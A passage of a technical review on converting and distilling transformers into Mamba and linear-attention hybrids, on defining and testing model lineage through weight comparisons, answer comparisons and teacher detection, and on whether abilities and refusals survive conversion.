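In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) distil a transformer into Mamba in two stages, because earlier attempts to do it directly had often lost much of the teacher's performance. They first replace softmax attention with linear attention that uses a learned $\phi$, training it to reproduce the softmax attention's outputs. They then put the weights into a Mamba layer whose decay starts at exactly 1, so that earlier inputs do not fade, and whose gate and convolution initially have no effect. With these settings, the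 layer starts out computing linear attention. Everything outside the mixers starts as a copy of the teacher. Further training of the whole model then lets it use Mamba's extra parts. The method uses 10 billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters.

There is no obvious moment in this second stage at which the model stops being one type and becomes the other. On the first training step the new layer has Mamba's code and linear attention's function, and a tiny change in the decay is enough to separate them. (An error in the paper's first version kept the decay from training properly, and the team had to repeat every experiment.)

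In September 2026, Raje and colleagues introduced a method in which the student also imitates the teacher on text the student has written. They keep every fourth attention layer, copy the compatible matrices into Gated DeltaNet layers, and add new gates and a convolution. They first train only the converted layers, on 100 million tokens, and then the whole model on the teacher's predictions for another 900 million. These steps resemble HALO without the search for the best layers. The student then writes 2 billion tokens of text, and the teacher supplies its probabilities at every position.

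This addresses a weakness of training only on fixed texts, where the student never has to recover from its own errors. When a recurrent model makes a mistake, the mistake enters its state and affects every later prediction. Raje and colleagues start with passages of 512 tokens and double the length whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000.

They also reverse the KL divergence, so that the average is weighted by the student's probabilities. In the two-token example this gives 0.31 instead of 0.23, because the student puts 40% on a token to which the teacher gives a low probability. After 400 million tokens of this training, the student solved 33% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with about 17% when it trained on text the teacher had generated. The student generated two thirds of its training text, so a lineage rule that counted only training on a teacher's text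 would miss most of this imitation.

At the other extreme, the student starts from random weights, can have any architecture, and learns only from the teacher's outputs. If the builder can run the teacher and both models use the same set of tokens, the builder can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities, as in HALO's fourth step. A builder who can reach the teacher only through a chat service has to train the student on the teacher's written answers.

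None of the methods above trains a completely fresh student, since all of them start with the parent's feed-forward blocks. The closest test is a version of MOHAWK in which Bick and colleagues skipped the first two stages but still copied everything outside the mixers. With 5 billion tokens, it averaged 54.5% on six language tests, against 62.7% for the full method. A completely fresh student would probably need far more data, because it would also have to relearn whatever the feed-forward blocks store. For comparison, a Mamba-2 model of similar size was trained without a teacher on 315 billion tokens.

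The table orders the methods roughly by how many of the parent's weights stay unchanged. Methods that retrain the whole model are listed by date.

| Method | Copied | New | Frozen at the end | Imitated | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liger, Lan and colleagues | All weights | Nothing | All but low-rank updates to queries, keys and values | Nothing | 20 million |
| LoLCATs, Zhang and colleagues | All weights | Learned $\phi$ | All but low-rank updates to the attention matrices | Attention outputs | 40 million |
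| *The Mamba in the Llama* | Query, key and value matrices; feed-forward blocks | Other Mamba weights | Feed-forward blocks | Predictions | 20 billion |
| MOHAWK, Bick and colleagues | Everything outside the mixers; matrices feeding them | Mamba-specific parts | Feed-forward blocks, optionally | Attention grids, layer outputs, predictions | 3 billion |
| RADLADS, Goldstein and colleagues | Attention matrices; rest of the model | Parts specific to the new mixer | Nothing | Layer outputs, predictions | 350–700 million |
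| HALO, Chen and colleagues | Attention matrices; rest of the model | Output gates | Nothing | Layer outputs, predictions | 2.3 billion |
| Two-stage route, Moudgil and colleagues | Query, key and value matrices; everything outside the mixers | Learned $\phi$, Mamba-specific parts | Nothing | Attention outputs, then further distillation | 10 billion |
| On-policy, Raje and colleagues | Compatible attention matrices; rest of the model | Gates, convolution | Nothing | Layer outputs, predictions, including on the student's own text | 3 billion |
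| Fresh student | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Predictions or written answers | Depends on the student |

### A conversion in which the copying failed

Most of these methods both copy weights, which would make a model "converted", and train it by imitation, which would make it "distilled". An experiment from August 2026 shows how hard the two can be to separate even within one model. In *Stuck on "A"*, Bao (2026) used a single rented GPU to replace 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a relative of Gated DeltaNet.

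In Bao's first two versions, the parent's query, key, value and output matrices were supposed to be copied into the new layers, but later checks showed that neither attempt had worked. The checks used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. In the first version, the weights had a similarity of zero to the parent's and 0.69 to the random starting values, so the copying had never happened. In the second, the new layers' behaviour had an average similarity of only 0.007 to that of the old ones. The third version no longer copied these matrices, and a test of its layers' behaviour gave a similarity of 0.434.

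The new mixers therefore had to learn by imitating the parent. Bao first trained each to match the layer it replaced, with the rest of the model frozen, and then trained the student on the teacher's predictions for 57.3 million tokens. This second stage also updated the feed-forward blocks but kept the embeddings, the output layer and the seven remaining attention layers frozen. Training on a further 8.2 million tokens repaired the model's ability to answer questions in particular formats.

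Some of the finished model's weights are exact copies of the parent's, and others began as copies and then changed. The 194 million weights in the new mixers did not start as copies, and they make up about 42% of the weights that Bao trained in the second stage. The model as a whole is a conversion, but its new mixers come entirely from distillation.

This was one training run of one small model, so it doesn't show that copying is a bad idea. Chen and colleagues and Raje and colleagues both copy the same matrices successfully into other linear mixers. KDA may be a harder target, since Bao notes that HALO's training broke down when Chen and colleagues tried it with that mixer. Bao also believed at first that the copying had worked, which is more worrying for a lineage rule. A form describing the first version would have recorded a weight transfer that never happened, and only a comparison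 of the weights exposed the mistake.

### Models converted partway through training

A developer can also convert a model before it has finished training. For example, *MiniCPM-SALA* (2026) describes an openly available 9-billion-parameter model from the MiniCPM Team. The team used a modified form of HALO to convert an intermediate version of its transformer MiniCPM-4.0, which had trained on 7 trillion tokens. Three quarters of the layers became Lightning Attention layers. The team left the first and last layers unconverted for stability and used HALO's scores to choose which of the others to convert.

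The conversion trained only the new linear layers, using 1.3 billion tokens. The team then skipped HALO's final fine-tuning and instead trained the entire model on about 1.3 trillion tokens of short passages, 216 billion of increasingly long ones, and 418 billion of instructions and worked answers. The total was nearly 2 trillion tokens, about 850 times what HALO normally uses.

When the team introduced the long passages, it changed the architecture a second time, switching the remaining softmax layers to *sparse attention*, which compares each token only with selected parts of the text. This added no parameters. These layers still store the full cache, so the model's memory use keeps growing with the length of the text.

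The MiniCPM Team estimates that conversion saves about 75% compared with training from scratch. The remaining quarter is still far more than the tiny fractions that research papers report, partly because the 2 trillion tokens were used for much more than changing the mixer. They also covered new data, longer inputs and instruction training, which a transformer would have needed too. A few billion tokens are enough to produce a working hybrid, but a competitive product may need much longer training, and each round moves the model further from its parent.

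It is also unclear which model is MiniCPM-SALA's parent. The hybrid descends from an intermediate version of MiniCPM-4.0. MiniCPM-4.0 then continued training as a transformer to about 8 trillion tokens, so the finished model is closer to a sibling of MiniCPM-SALA. An authority that had approved MiniCPM-4.0 might never have seen the intermediate version.

Continued pre-training can also convert a model. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes putting a new kind of attention in three of every four layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, then continuing pre-training for 85 billion tokens. This is 37 times HALO's token budget, and the model is about half the size of Qwen3-8B.

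Many prominent hybrids were not made by converting a transformer. According to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), the developers of Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, gpt-oss and Kimi K3 fixed the mix of layers during pre-training. Such hybrids can still be changed afterwards. The paper's own method cuts down their remaining full-attention layers without further training.

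## Lineage: kinds of descent and how descent is shown

Liger copies a transformer's weights without using a teacher, while HALO copies weights and also uses a teacher. A student model trained from scratch learns from a teacher but copies no weights. A lineage rule must define whether copied weights, training by a teacher, or both count as descent. An authority also needs a way to check whether such a link exists, because models can resemble each other without being related.

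### Weight ancestry and output ancestry

A model has *weight ancestry* from an earlier model if its training started from at least some of the earlier model's weights. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, call two models independent if they started from separate sets of random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, likewise treat a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, however well it imitates the teacher.

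Both definitions are symmetric. Two fine-tuned versions of the same base model count as related, although neither descends from the other. A lineage rule must also specify which model descends from which, because an authority that has examined one version may never have seen the other.

A model has *output ancestry* from an earlier model if its training used something that the earlier model computed, such as written answers, next-token probabilities or the outputs of single layers. *Leave It to the Experts* (2025) offers a formal definition. A student $f_S$ belongs to the set of models distilled from a teacher $f_T$ if there is some distillation loss $\mathcal{L}$ and some training set $D$ for which

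$$f_S = \arg\min_f \mathcal{L}(f, f_T; D)$$

In words, no other model matches the teacher better on that data. This doesn't work well as a definition of ancestry, because it leaves out how the builder actually trained the student, which a lineage rule has to include. It would count models that match the teacher by coincidence, which are easy to find if $D$ can be very small, and exclude a real student whose training stopped short of the minimum.

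A thought experiment separates both kinds of ancestry from resemblance. Suppose the earlier model had started from different random weights. A fine-tuned copy would have turned out differently because it received that model's weights, and so would a student, because it learned from that model's outputs. A model that shares only the earlier model's training data or design would have turned out the same.

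Zhu and colleagues checked whether shared data and design alone could produce a false sign of weight ancestry in their tests. They trained two models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They found no convincing sign of dependence between the models at any of four stages of training, up to 18 billion tokens.

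The table applies the two definitions to four cases.

| Model | Weight ancestry | Output ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned copy, trained on text written by people | Yes | No |
| Hybrid with copied feed-forward blocks and new mixers that learned to imitate the old ones | Yes, but not in the mixers | Yes |
| Fresh student trained on a teacher's probabilities | No | Yes |
| Model whose web data happens to contain another model's text | No | Yes, but its builder may not know |

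The fine-tuned copy and the fresh student are easy to classify. Like Bao's converted model, the hybrid has parts with different histories, so a form with one box for "parent model" can't describe it properly.

Models trained on web data are the hardest case. If training on any amount of another model's text counts as descent, many recent models may descend from the popular chatbots, and their builders couldn't list all the ancestors. If only deliberate imitation counts, the authority has to establish what the builder intended. Counting only text that the builder obtained from a model, or knew a model had written, might be more workable.

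Setting a minimum amount of text is also difficult. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, trained small students on the answers of three different teachers and could identify the right teacher after only 32 examples. But those students were training on nothing else at the time, so the result doesn't show that 32 examples scattered through trillions of tokens of web text would leave a trace.

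### Degree, chains and several parents

Weight ancestry is a matter of degree, because a builder can copy any share of a model. Thakur and Khoury copied 0, 4, 8, 12 or all 16 blocks of one small network into another, independently trained network. They labelled the result "related" if at least eight blocks came from the first network. Their similarity score rose with the number of copied blocks, so the cutoff of eight was a choice made for the experiment. A network with four copied blocks still has some weight ancestry under the definition above.

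Further training can make copied weights less similar to the originals, but it doesn't change where they came from. Code Llama, which was made by extensively training Llama 2 further, scores 0.336 on Thakur and Khoury's similarity scale, where an exact copy scores 1. Llama 2's chat version scores 0.995. A lineage rule based on history would treat the two models alike, but one based on a similarity score might not.

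Output ancestry also comes in degrees, but these are harder to put on one scale because builders can use different amounts and different kinds of a teacher's material.

Neither kind of descent passes simply down a chain of models. Suppose hybrid B copies the feed-forward blocks of transformer A but has new mixers, and model C then copies only B's mixers. C has weight ancestry from B, and B has it from A, but none of C's weights came from A. An authority must either trace each part separately or declare that an ancestor's ancestor always counts as an ancestor.

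Output ancestry raises a similar problem when A's answers train B and B's answers train C, because C is never trained on anything A produced. Whether C can still acquire A's traits is a separate question that experiments can address. A rule that counts every kind of indirect link will cover many models. Rawat and colleagues warn that the possible teachers in their study have probably built on one another.

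A model can also have several parents. In a linear merge, the builder averages the weights of two models,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = w\,\theta_A + (1-w)\,\theta_B$$

where $w$ is A's share. Every weight in the result then has two parents, so tracing the parts separately doesn't help. A model can have several teachers too. X-Coder-SFT-Qwen3-8B, one of the models that Rawat and colleagues examined, learned to program from the answers of several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a larger Qwen3 model. A further model, o3-mini, supplied the questions. Under the definition above, o3-mini is an output ancestor as well, although X-Coder's builders used it to set problems rather than to solve them.

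### Records of descent

The most direct evidence of descent is a log kept during training. A good log records the starting checkpoint (the saved weights from which training began), the data and any teacher model, but outsiders usually see much less.

On Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models, uploaders can declare one or more base models for each model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists four relations to a base model: adapter (a small set of added weights), merge, quantized (the same weights stored less precisely) and finetune. It doesn't list conversion or distillation. An uploader would probably have to list a converted hybrid as a finetune, and none of the four relations fits a fresh student. A separate field links a model to its newer version, but the newer version need not have started from the older one's weights.

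Researchers have used such declarations to map descent on a large scale. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* analyses 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and finds sprawling family trees that vary widely in size and structure. Any errors or gaps in the information people entered carry over into these trees.

Some declarations are false. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a hypothetical startup that fine-tunes a licensed model and claims to have trained it from scratch. Builders can also be honestly mistaken, as Bao was in believing that a weight transfer had worked. Other records also have limits. Thakur and Khoury point out that a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from a file) changes after any edit to the weights, so it can identify only exact copies. Methods that prove how a model was trained need detailed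 transcripts, which models already in circulation lack.

The teacher's owner may have better records of output ancestry than the student's builder. According to Rawat and colleagues, major AI companies look for distillation by monitoring the requests they receive, for example by linking the network addresses the requests come from. An outside authority would need the company's cooperation to use this evidence.

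Builders will probably be more willing to hand over logs and weights when descent brings an approval than when it brings a supervision order. Tests on the finished model are most useful when a builder has reason to hide the model's descent, but an authority would also want them for approvals, in case a builder falsely claims an approved parent.

### Tests that compare weights

If the authority has the weights of both models, it can look for traces of copying. Thakur and Khoury's test starts from the fact that a feed-forward block uses one matrix, $W_{\text{in}}$, to lengthen each vector and another, $W_{\text{out}}$, to shorten it again. They multiply the two and split the result into two parts:

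$$M = W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{d}\, I + E$$

Here $d$ is the length of the vectors, $\mathrm{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the numbers on the matrix's diagonal, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Training tends to produce a large first part in any network whose layers add their results to their inputs, so a large first part isn't evidence that two models are related. Thakur and Khoury remove it and keep $E$, which they call a centred residual signature. They then pair the blocks of the two models and average the cosine similarity of their signatures. Two models count as related if they score higher than the reference model does with any of a set of independent models.

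The test had a reported *AUROC* of 1.0 on a set of small language models with 30 million parameters. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1.0 means that every related pair scored above every unrelated one. The set had 21 related pairs, in which one model was a fine-tuned, pruned, quantized or otherwise modified copy of the other, and 24 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004.

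Three of the unrelated pairs were a teacher and its distilled student, and their scores averaged 0.002. This supports the claim that the test detects copied weights and not imitation. But the students imitated their teachers poorly, choosing the same next token only 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did, so they were an easier case for the test than close imitators would have been.

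Thakur and Khoury also compared Llama 2 with seven public models that have the same architecture but were trained independently. None scored above 0.0004, so a shared architecture alone doesn't produce a high score.

None of their cases involved replacing the attention layers. The test requires both models to have the same number of layers and the same vector length, and Thakur and Khoury exclude state-space models. The converted Qwen3-8B keeps its parent's 36 layers and vector length, so an authority could at least calculate the score from the feed-forward blocks. The score would probably be high, because HALO retrains those blocks on only 2.3 billion tokens, and Zhu and colleagues' tests still recognized a descendant of Llama 2 after 750 billion tokens of further training. But this extrapolates from models that kept their attention layers, and the authority would also need suitable independent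 models to set the threshold.

Tests that depend on the attention layers are less promising. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) measures how much the weights vary within each layer's query, key, value and output matrices, then compares the pattern across layers. This calculation is possible for the converted Qwen3-8B because Lightning Attention has the same four matrices, but some other mixers have no exact equivalents of them. *AttnDiff* (2026) needs attention activations from a running model, and only nine layers of the converted Qwen3-8B still use softmax attention.

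Zhu and colleagues designed one of their tests to work across architectures. It uses a common type of feed-forward block, also found in Qwen3, that multiplies a vector by two matrices separately and then combines the results entry by entry. Each entry is a *hidden unit*. The test runs the same text through both models and matches the hidden units that respond most similarly, first using the results of one matrix and then those of the other. The two matchings should agree if one block came from the other, but only by chance if the blocks are independent.

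The test converts the amount of agreement into a number between 0 and 1. For related models the number is close to zero, and for independent models it is about equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. The result was practically zero for all 69 related pairs, and the results for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly. The test also worked on models of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify which of Llama 3.1-8B's 32 layers Meta had probably used to initialize the 28 layers of Llama 3.2-3B.

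The same paper contains the closest thing to a test on a converted transformer. Zhu and colleagues compared the transformer Mistral-7B with StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid that took some of its layers from it. They used a simpler test that compares weights directly, one part at a time, and concluded that the two models probably share their embeddings and some attention matrices. Copied weights can therefore remain detectable after a change of architecture. However, this is only one pair of models, and the matched attention matrices were parts that the hybrid had kept.

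Another of their experiments complicates the distinction between copying and imitation. In a descendant of Llama 2, they replaced a feed-forward block with one twice as wide, which started from random weights and was trained to reproduce the old block's outputs. They did this separately for each of the 32 layers. The cross-architecture test still linked every new block to the original, with p-values of practically zero. Such a block has output ancestry but no weight ancestry, so a positive result for part of a model could indicate either kind of ancestry. Conversion methods often train new parts this way.

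*FNF* (2026) also describes a method for comparing models with different architectures and sizes. In its results, ChatGLM2 and ChatGLM3 resemble each other, while GLM4 differs from both. The first two share an architecture, but GLM4 has a new architecture and new training methods. Because both changed, this example can't show whether the method would recognize a descendant whose architecture alone had changed.

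Neither Thakur and Khoury's test nor Zhu and colleagues' shows which model came first. A strong match between MiniCPM-SALA and MiniCPM-4.0, for example, could mean that they are siblings or that they are parent and child. A negative result doesn't rule out a relationship, because heavy modification can weaken the signal, whether or not it is meant as a disguise.

### Tests that compare answers

An authority that can only send questions to a model has to judge descent from the model's behaviour. Nikolić and colleagues give two models the same random prompts and count how often both produce the same next token. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so they compare the suspected descendant with a set of control models as well. They conclude that it derives from the other model only if the two agree significantly more often than the suspected descendant agrees with any control.

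They tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, using up to 3,000 prompts per model. Of the derivations it reported, 90–95% were real (its *precision*), and it found 80–90% of all real derivations (its *recall*). Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the method began to detect similarities unrelated to descent. The choice of controls also matters a lot. With only four controls, chosen at random, precision fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other.

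This method doesn't require the two models to have the same architecture. However, Nikolić and colleagues list architectural changes as one reason it might miss a descendant, and they don't report accuracy separately for models with replaced attention layers.

A newer method, Stemma, looks for inherited mistakes. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) give the original model 3,000 multiple-choice questions and select 40 that it gets wrong. For each one, the model must usually choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. They then ask the suspected descendant the same 40 questions, with the options in four different orders, and count how many of the 160 answers match the original model's. Scholars similarly trace the descent of manuscripts through shared copying errors.

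Stemma was tested on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models, and 98 of the pairs were related. It had an AUROC of 0.967. With the threshold set so that it wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, it found 87.8% of the related ones.

On the same pairs, Nikolić and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 0.556, little better than guessing. Much of the difference seems to come from prompt format, since many original models received plain text while their descendants received it in a chat format. When every model received plain text, the older method scored 0.988 and Stemma 0.965, although Stemma still found more related pairs at the 1% threshold. An accuracy figure for such a test is therefore hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured.

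Stemma's set of models includes several described as distilled, but Zhang and colleagues group them by base model rather than by teacher. A version of Mistral 7B that learned from a DeepSeek-R1 model, for example, counts as a relative of Mistral. Their results are evidence that Stemma can detect weight ancestry after distillation, but not that it can identify the teacher.

None of the 56 models had its attention layers replaced. A faithful conversion might well keep its parent's characteristic mistakes, especially if it trained on the parent's probabilities, as in HALO, but a badly damaged one might lose them. Even a clear match between the two models' mistakes wouldn't show whether the model had copied its parent's weights or learned the mistakes from the parent's outputs.

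*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the original developer's training data to test whether another model is independent of the original. A developer can run these tests for its own models, but an authority would need data that companies are often reluctant to share. The tests also require either a lot of text from the suspected descendant or several newly trained models.

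### Tests for a teacher

To find out whether a model learned from a particular teacher, Rawat and colleagues compare it with an earlier version of itself. For each possible teacher $T$, they collect the teacher's answers $y$ and calculate

$$\text{score}(T) = \mathrm{mean}\left[\ell_R(y) - \ell_S(y)\right]$$

where $S$ is the suspected student, $R$ is the earlier version and $\ell$ measures how unlikely a model finds each token of an answer, on average. A high score means that training made the teacher's answers much less surprising to the student.

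The earlier version matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. Suppose the student's value of $\ell$ is 0.9 for teacher A's answers and 0.6 for teacher B's, and the earlier version's values were 1.4 and 0.7. Training improved the fit to A by 0.5 and the fit to B by only 0.1, so A is the more likely teacher, even though the student fits B's answers better.

In controlled experiments with 19 students and four possible teachers, the method identified the right teacher for every student. When it used $\ell_S$ without the earlier version, it was right for only two. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven publicly released models. This result required the teacher's reasoning; accuracy fell to zero when Rawat and colleagues used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers.

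It is harder to decide whether any of the candidates taught a model at all. The best candidate must beat the runner-up by a clear margin on two separate sets of prompts. This stricter test detected 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 that had learned from two reasoning models but only one of the seven taught by Llama 3.3. Rawat and colleagues then removed the true teacher from the candidates. The test produced no false positives when they had set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but it produced five in 19 cases when they had set it without any students of that teacher.

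Rawat and colleagues assume that each student has at most one teacher among the candidates, and they leave cases with several teachers to future work. They also apply the method to models whose history is unclear, and find signs that Alibaba's QwQ-32B learned from DeepSeek-R1. The release dates fit this, since DeepSeek-R1 came out between QwQ-32B's preview and final versions. They call these results preliminary.

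A fresh student is a problem for this method because it has no earlier version except random weights. A related model could serve as the reference, but a one-off student may have none. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) describes a method that needs only the student's weights, not the teacher's weights or the training data. Like Rawat and colleagues' method, it can be used to choose between possible teachers.

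A different problem arises in the running case. The obvious reference for the converted Qwen3-8B is its earlier version, the original Qwen3-8B, which was also its teacher. On average, no model can predict text sampled from the original better than the original itself, so the true teacher's score can't rise above zero, however faithfully the student has learned. An older Qwen model could serve as the reference, but a high score wouldn't show whether the converted model had imitated Qwen3-8B or simply inherited its weights, and only a training log would settle that.

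## What a converted or distilled model inherits

Logs and tests can show that a converted model descends from an approved one. But an authority that extends an approval to a model's descendants also assumes that they keep the properties it examined in the original. Researchers have often tested this assumption for abilities, but hardly ever for safety training. They have also found that a student model can pick up traits from its teacher that nobody meant to pass on.

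### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format

Bao's converted model was a close copy of Qwen3-0.6B-Base by the usual measure, *prediction loss*. This is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next. After the main distillation stage, the loss was 2.94, compared with 2.81 for the original, so the converted model typically gave the correct token about 88% as much probability. But its accuracy on C-Eval, a Chinese exam with four options per question, fell from 50.6% to 28.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

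Either the conversion had destroyed the knowledge, or the model still had it but could no longer express it as an option letter. To find out which, Bao made 161 new questions from the training text and asked each one four times, moving the options along one place each time, so that a right answer such as "Paris" appeared once each as A, B, C and D. A model that still has the knowledge should choose "Paris" wherever it appears, while one that has lost it should do badly in every position. A model stuck on one letter will be right exactly once in four attempts.

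The converted model answered "A" 81% of the time. For 106 of the 161 questions, it gave the same letter in all four rotations of the answer options, and for 112 it was right in exactly one of the four. Its overall accuracy was 36%, compared with 66% for the original.

Bao then trained it for another 1,000 steps on questions and answers. These included 6,250 multiple-choice questions that the original had answered correctly in every rotation, with the correct answers spread evenly across the letters. Accuracy on C-Eval rose to 41.3%, and the model got 47 of Bao's own questions right in all four rotations, up from 7. It still answered "A" 58.5% of the time. Its prediction loss got slightly worse, rising from 2.94 to 2.98.

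The repair data didn't overlap with C-Eval, and 8.2 million tokens are too few to teach the contents of an exam, so much of the knowledge had probably survived the conversion. Some may still have been lost, since the model remained about nine points below the original, and Bao never tested whether it could rank the answers without their letters. Bao also used the same C-Eval questions repeatedly to choose between saved versions of the model, which tends to inflate the final score.

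Just after conversion, a model could therefore fail a test of dangerous knowledge that it would pass after a short repair.

### Ranking answers and writing them

Some tests, however, don't show the damage. *When Perplexity Lies* (Kostelec, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of scoring QRWKV6-7B-Instruct, a recurrent model converted from the transformer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first, the model is given each possible answer, and the one to which it assigns the highest probability counts as its choice. In the second, the model has to write an answer token by token.

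| Test | Original, ranking | Converted, ranking | Original, writing | Converted, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.5 | 81.4 | 91.9 | 75.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 55.0 | 56.3 | 87.7 | 62.4 |
| HellaSwag (how a scene continues) | 80.5 | 79.0 | 82.3 | 49.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 71.4 | 71.1 | 66.2 | 57.5 |

On average, the converted model scored 0.2 points lower than its parent when it ranked answers and 20.8 points lower when it wrote them. Ranking doesn't require a model to build on its own output, so it doesn't reveal the errors that accumulate in a recurrent model's state.

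The two methods also differ in other ways, since even the original's score on ARC-Challenge changes by more than 30 points between them. Some of the gap could come from answers in the wrong format, as in Bao's model. Bao points out that one of Kostelec and colleagues' converted models chose "A" on 79.5% of HellaSwag questions. But format is unlikely to explain the whole gap. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, QRWKV6 scored 17.4% and its parent 90.2%. Raje and colleagues tested the same pair separately and got 27.4% and 91.9%.

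Kostelec and colleagues then designed their own conversion around written answers. They converted Qwen3-0.6B, keeping seven of its 28 attention layers. The converted model retained 86–90% of the original's accuracy on knowledge tests, but only 60% on GSM8K, 56% on a programming test and 58% on a set of long-document tasks. A version with no attention layers retained 40% on GSM8K.

Ranking tests could also have misled the researchers about how to convert the model. Letting the remaining attention layers change during instruction training lowered the model's score by 5.2 points when it wrote its answers, but by only 0.4 points when it ranked answers. An authority that relied on ranking scores would have seen almost no difference between the two versions.

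### Long texts and mathematics

A converted model can also outperform its parent. Chen and colleagues used HALO, the method in the running case, to convert the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, then tested both models on finding a planted fact in a long text. At 64,000 tokens, the original found it 99.5% of the time and the converted model 90.6%. At 128,000 tokens, the original scored 38.6% and the converted model 79.9%. At 256,000, the scores were 18.4% and 74.3%. An authority that relied on tests of the parent would have underestimated the converted model at the two longer lengths.

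Much of the gain seems to come from removing the position encoding in the remaining attention layers rather than from linear attention. When Chen and colleagues left the encoding in, the converted model scored only 19.7% at 128,000 tokens.

Raje and colleagues retested Chen and colleagues' two smaller models on harder tasks. The one converted from Qwen3-4B still found a single fact 88–96% of the time in texts of up to 32,000 tokens. But it picked out the right fact from several similar ones only 28–37% of the time, compared with 99–100% for its parent. Across six sets of mathematics problems, it averaged 6.4% and its parent 58.5%. The model converted from Qwen3-1.7B averaged 1.8% on the same problems and its parent 45.5%. This second model had come much closer to its parent on common-sense questions in Chen and colleagues' tests, scoring 55.9% to the parent's 58.5%.

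HALO trains on ordinary web text, which may be part of the reason. Raje and colleagues' own method also trains the student on text it wrote, and the training included mathematics and retrieval problems. This restored both abilities, though unevenly. The model they converted from Qwen3-4B solved 92.0% of MATH-500, a standard problem set, against 96.4% for the original. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, it solved 52.5%, against 73.8%. Their other converted model beat its parent on GSM8K (84.8% against 80.2%) and on one retrieval task at 32,000 tokens (100% against 76.2%). A descendant's abilities therefore depend both on its parent and on what the builder trains it to recover.

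An average can hide such differences. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) tests a method for choosing the starting values of the new layers on Qwen3-8B, the model in the running case, though with a different recipe. A converted version averaged 70.0 on twelve tests, close to the original's 70.7, but scored 70.2 on MMLU against the original's 74.9. The starting values made a large difference early in training. After 100 million tokens, the model scored 66.2 on MMLU with the calibrated values and 31.8 with the baseline ones. After 700 million, the scores were 70.2 and 67.9.

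Results from small models don't reliably predict those from larger ones. When Haller and colleagues converted a transformer with about 140 million parameters, the version with Kimi Delta Attention kept 90% of its parent's score and the version with Gated DeltaNet kept 89%. At 1.7 billion parameters, the Kimi Delta Attention version kept 82% and the Gated DeltaNet version kept 94%.

Much of what a converted model inherits comes from the copied weights. In *The Mamba in the Llama*, prediction became significantly worse when the new model didn't start from the transformer's weights, both for hybrids and for models with no attention. A student trained from scratch with the same teacher would probably inherit less of the teacher's ability for the same amount of training.

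### Refusals and other safety training

An authority may care less about a model's exam results than about whether it refuses dangerous requests. Developers usually train a model to refuse such requests after pre-training, and direct evidence on whether those refusals survive conversion is hard to find. In their main tests, Chen and colleagues, Kostelec and colleagues, and Raje and colleagues measure knowledge, reasoning, retrieval and similar abilities, but not refusals. Chen and colleagues warn that conversion may weaken alignment, which is plausible, but they don't measure the effect. Comparisons of a model's hidden behaviours or internal workings before and after conversion seem just as scarce.

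The closest available measure is instruction-following, which developers also train in after pre-training. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, QRWKV6 scored 46.6% and its parent 71.4%. Kostelec and colleagues' own hybrid scored 46.7% and its parent 57.1%, even though the last stage of the conversion used instructions and answers. These losses are substantial, but IFEval doesn't measure refusals. A damaged model might refuse fewer dangerous requests, or it might just be worse at carrying them out.

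Bao's statement that "persona alignment" survives conversion is easy to misread, because Bao trained in the persona, called Qingyi, only after the conversion and repair. It converted a base model, which had no assistant persona to lose. C-Eval accuracy was 41.3% before the persona training and 41.8% after it. So a converted model can learn a new persona without losing exam accuracy, but the experiment can't show whether alignment from before the conversion would survive. Bao also lists unstable refusals among the finished model's limitations.

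Software bugs can distort tests of a converted model's conduct. Several of Bao's tests wrongly suggested that the model hadn't adopted the persona. A bug had made the new layers ignore their stored state, so the model wrote incoherent text from the second token on. Fixing the bug required no retraining.

Some indirect evidence suggests that refusals could survive conversion. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) locates refusal behaviour mainly in the feed-forward blocks and in the middle of the network. Conversion methods usually copy the feed-forward blocks, so they may carry refusals over too. However, the paper compares aligned models with unaligned ones, not transformers with their converted versions. HALO also retrains the copied blocks. And Bao's model suggests that a network can retain knowledge it can no longer use, which could also happen to refusals.

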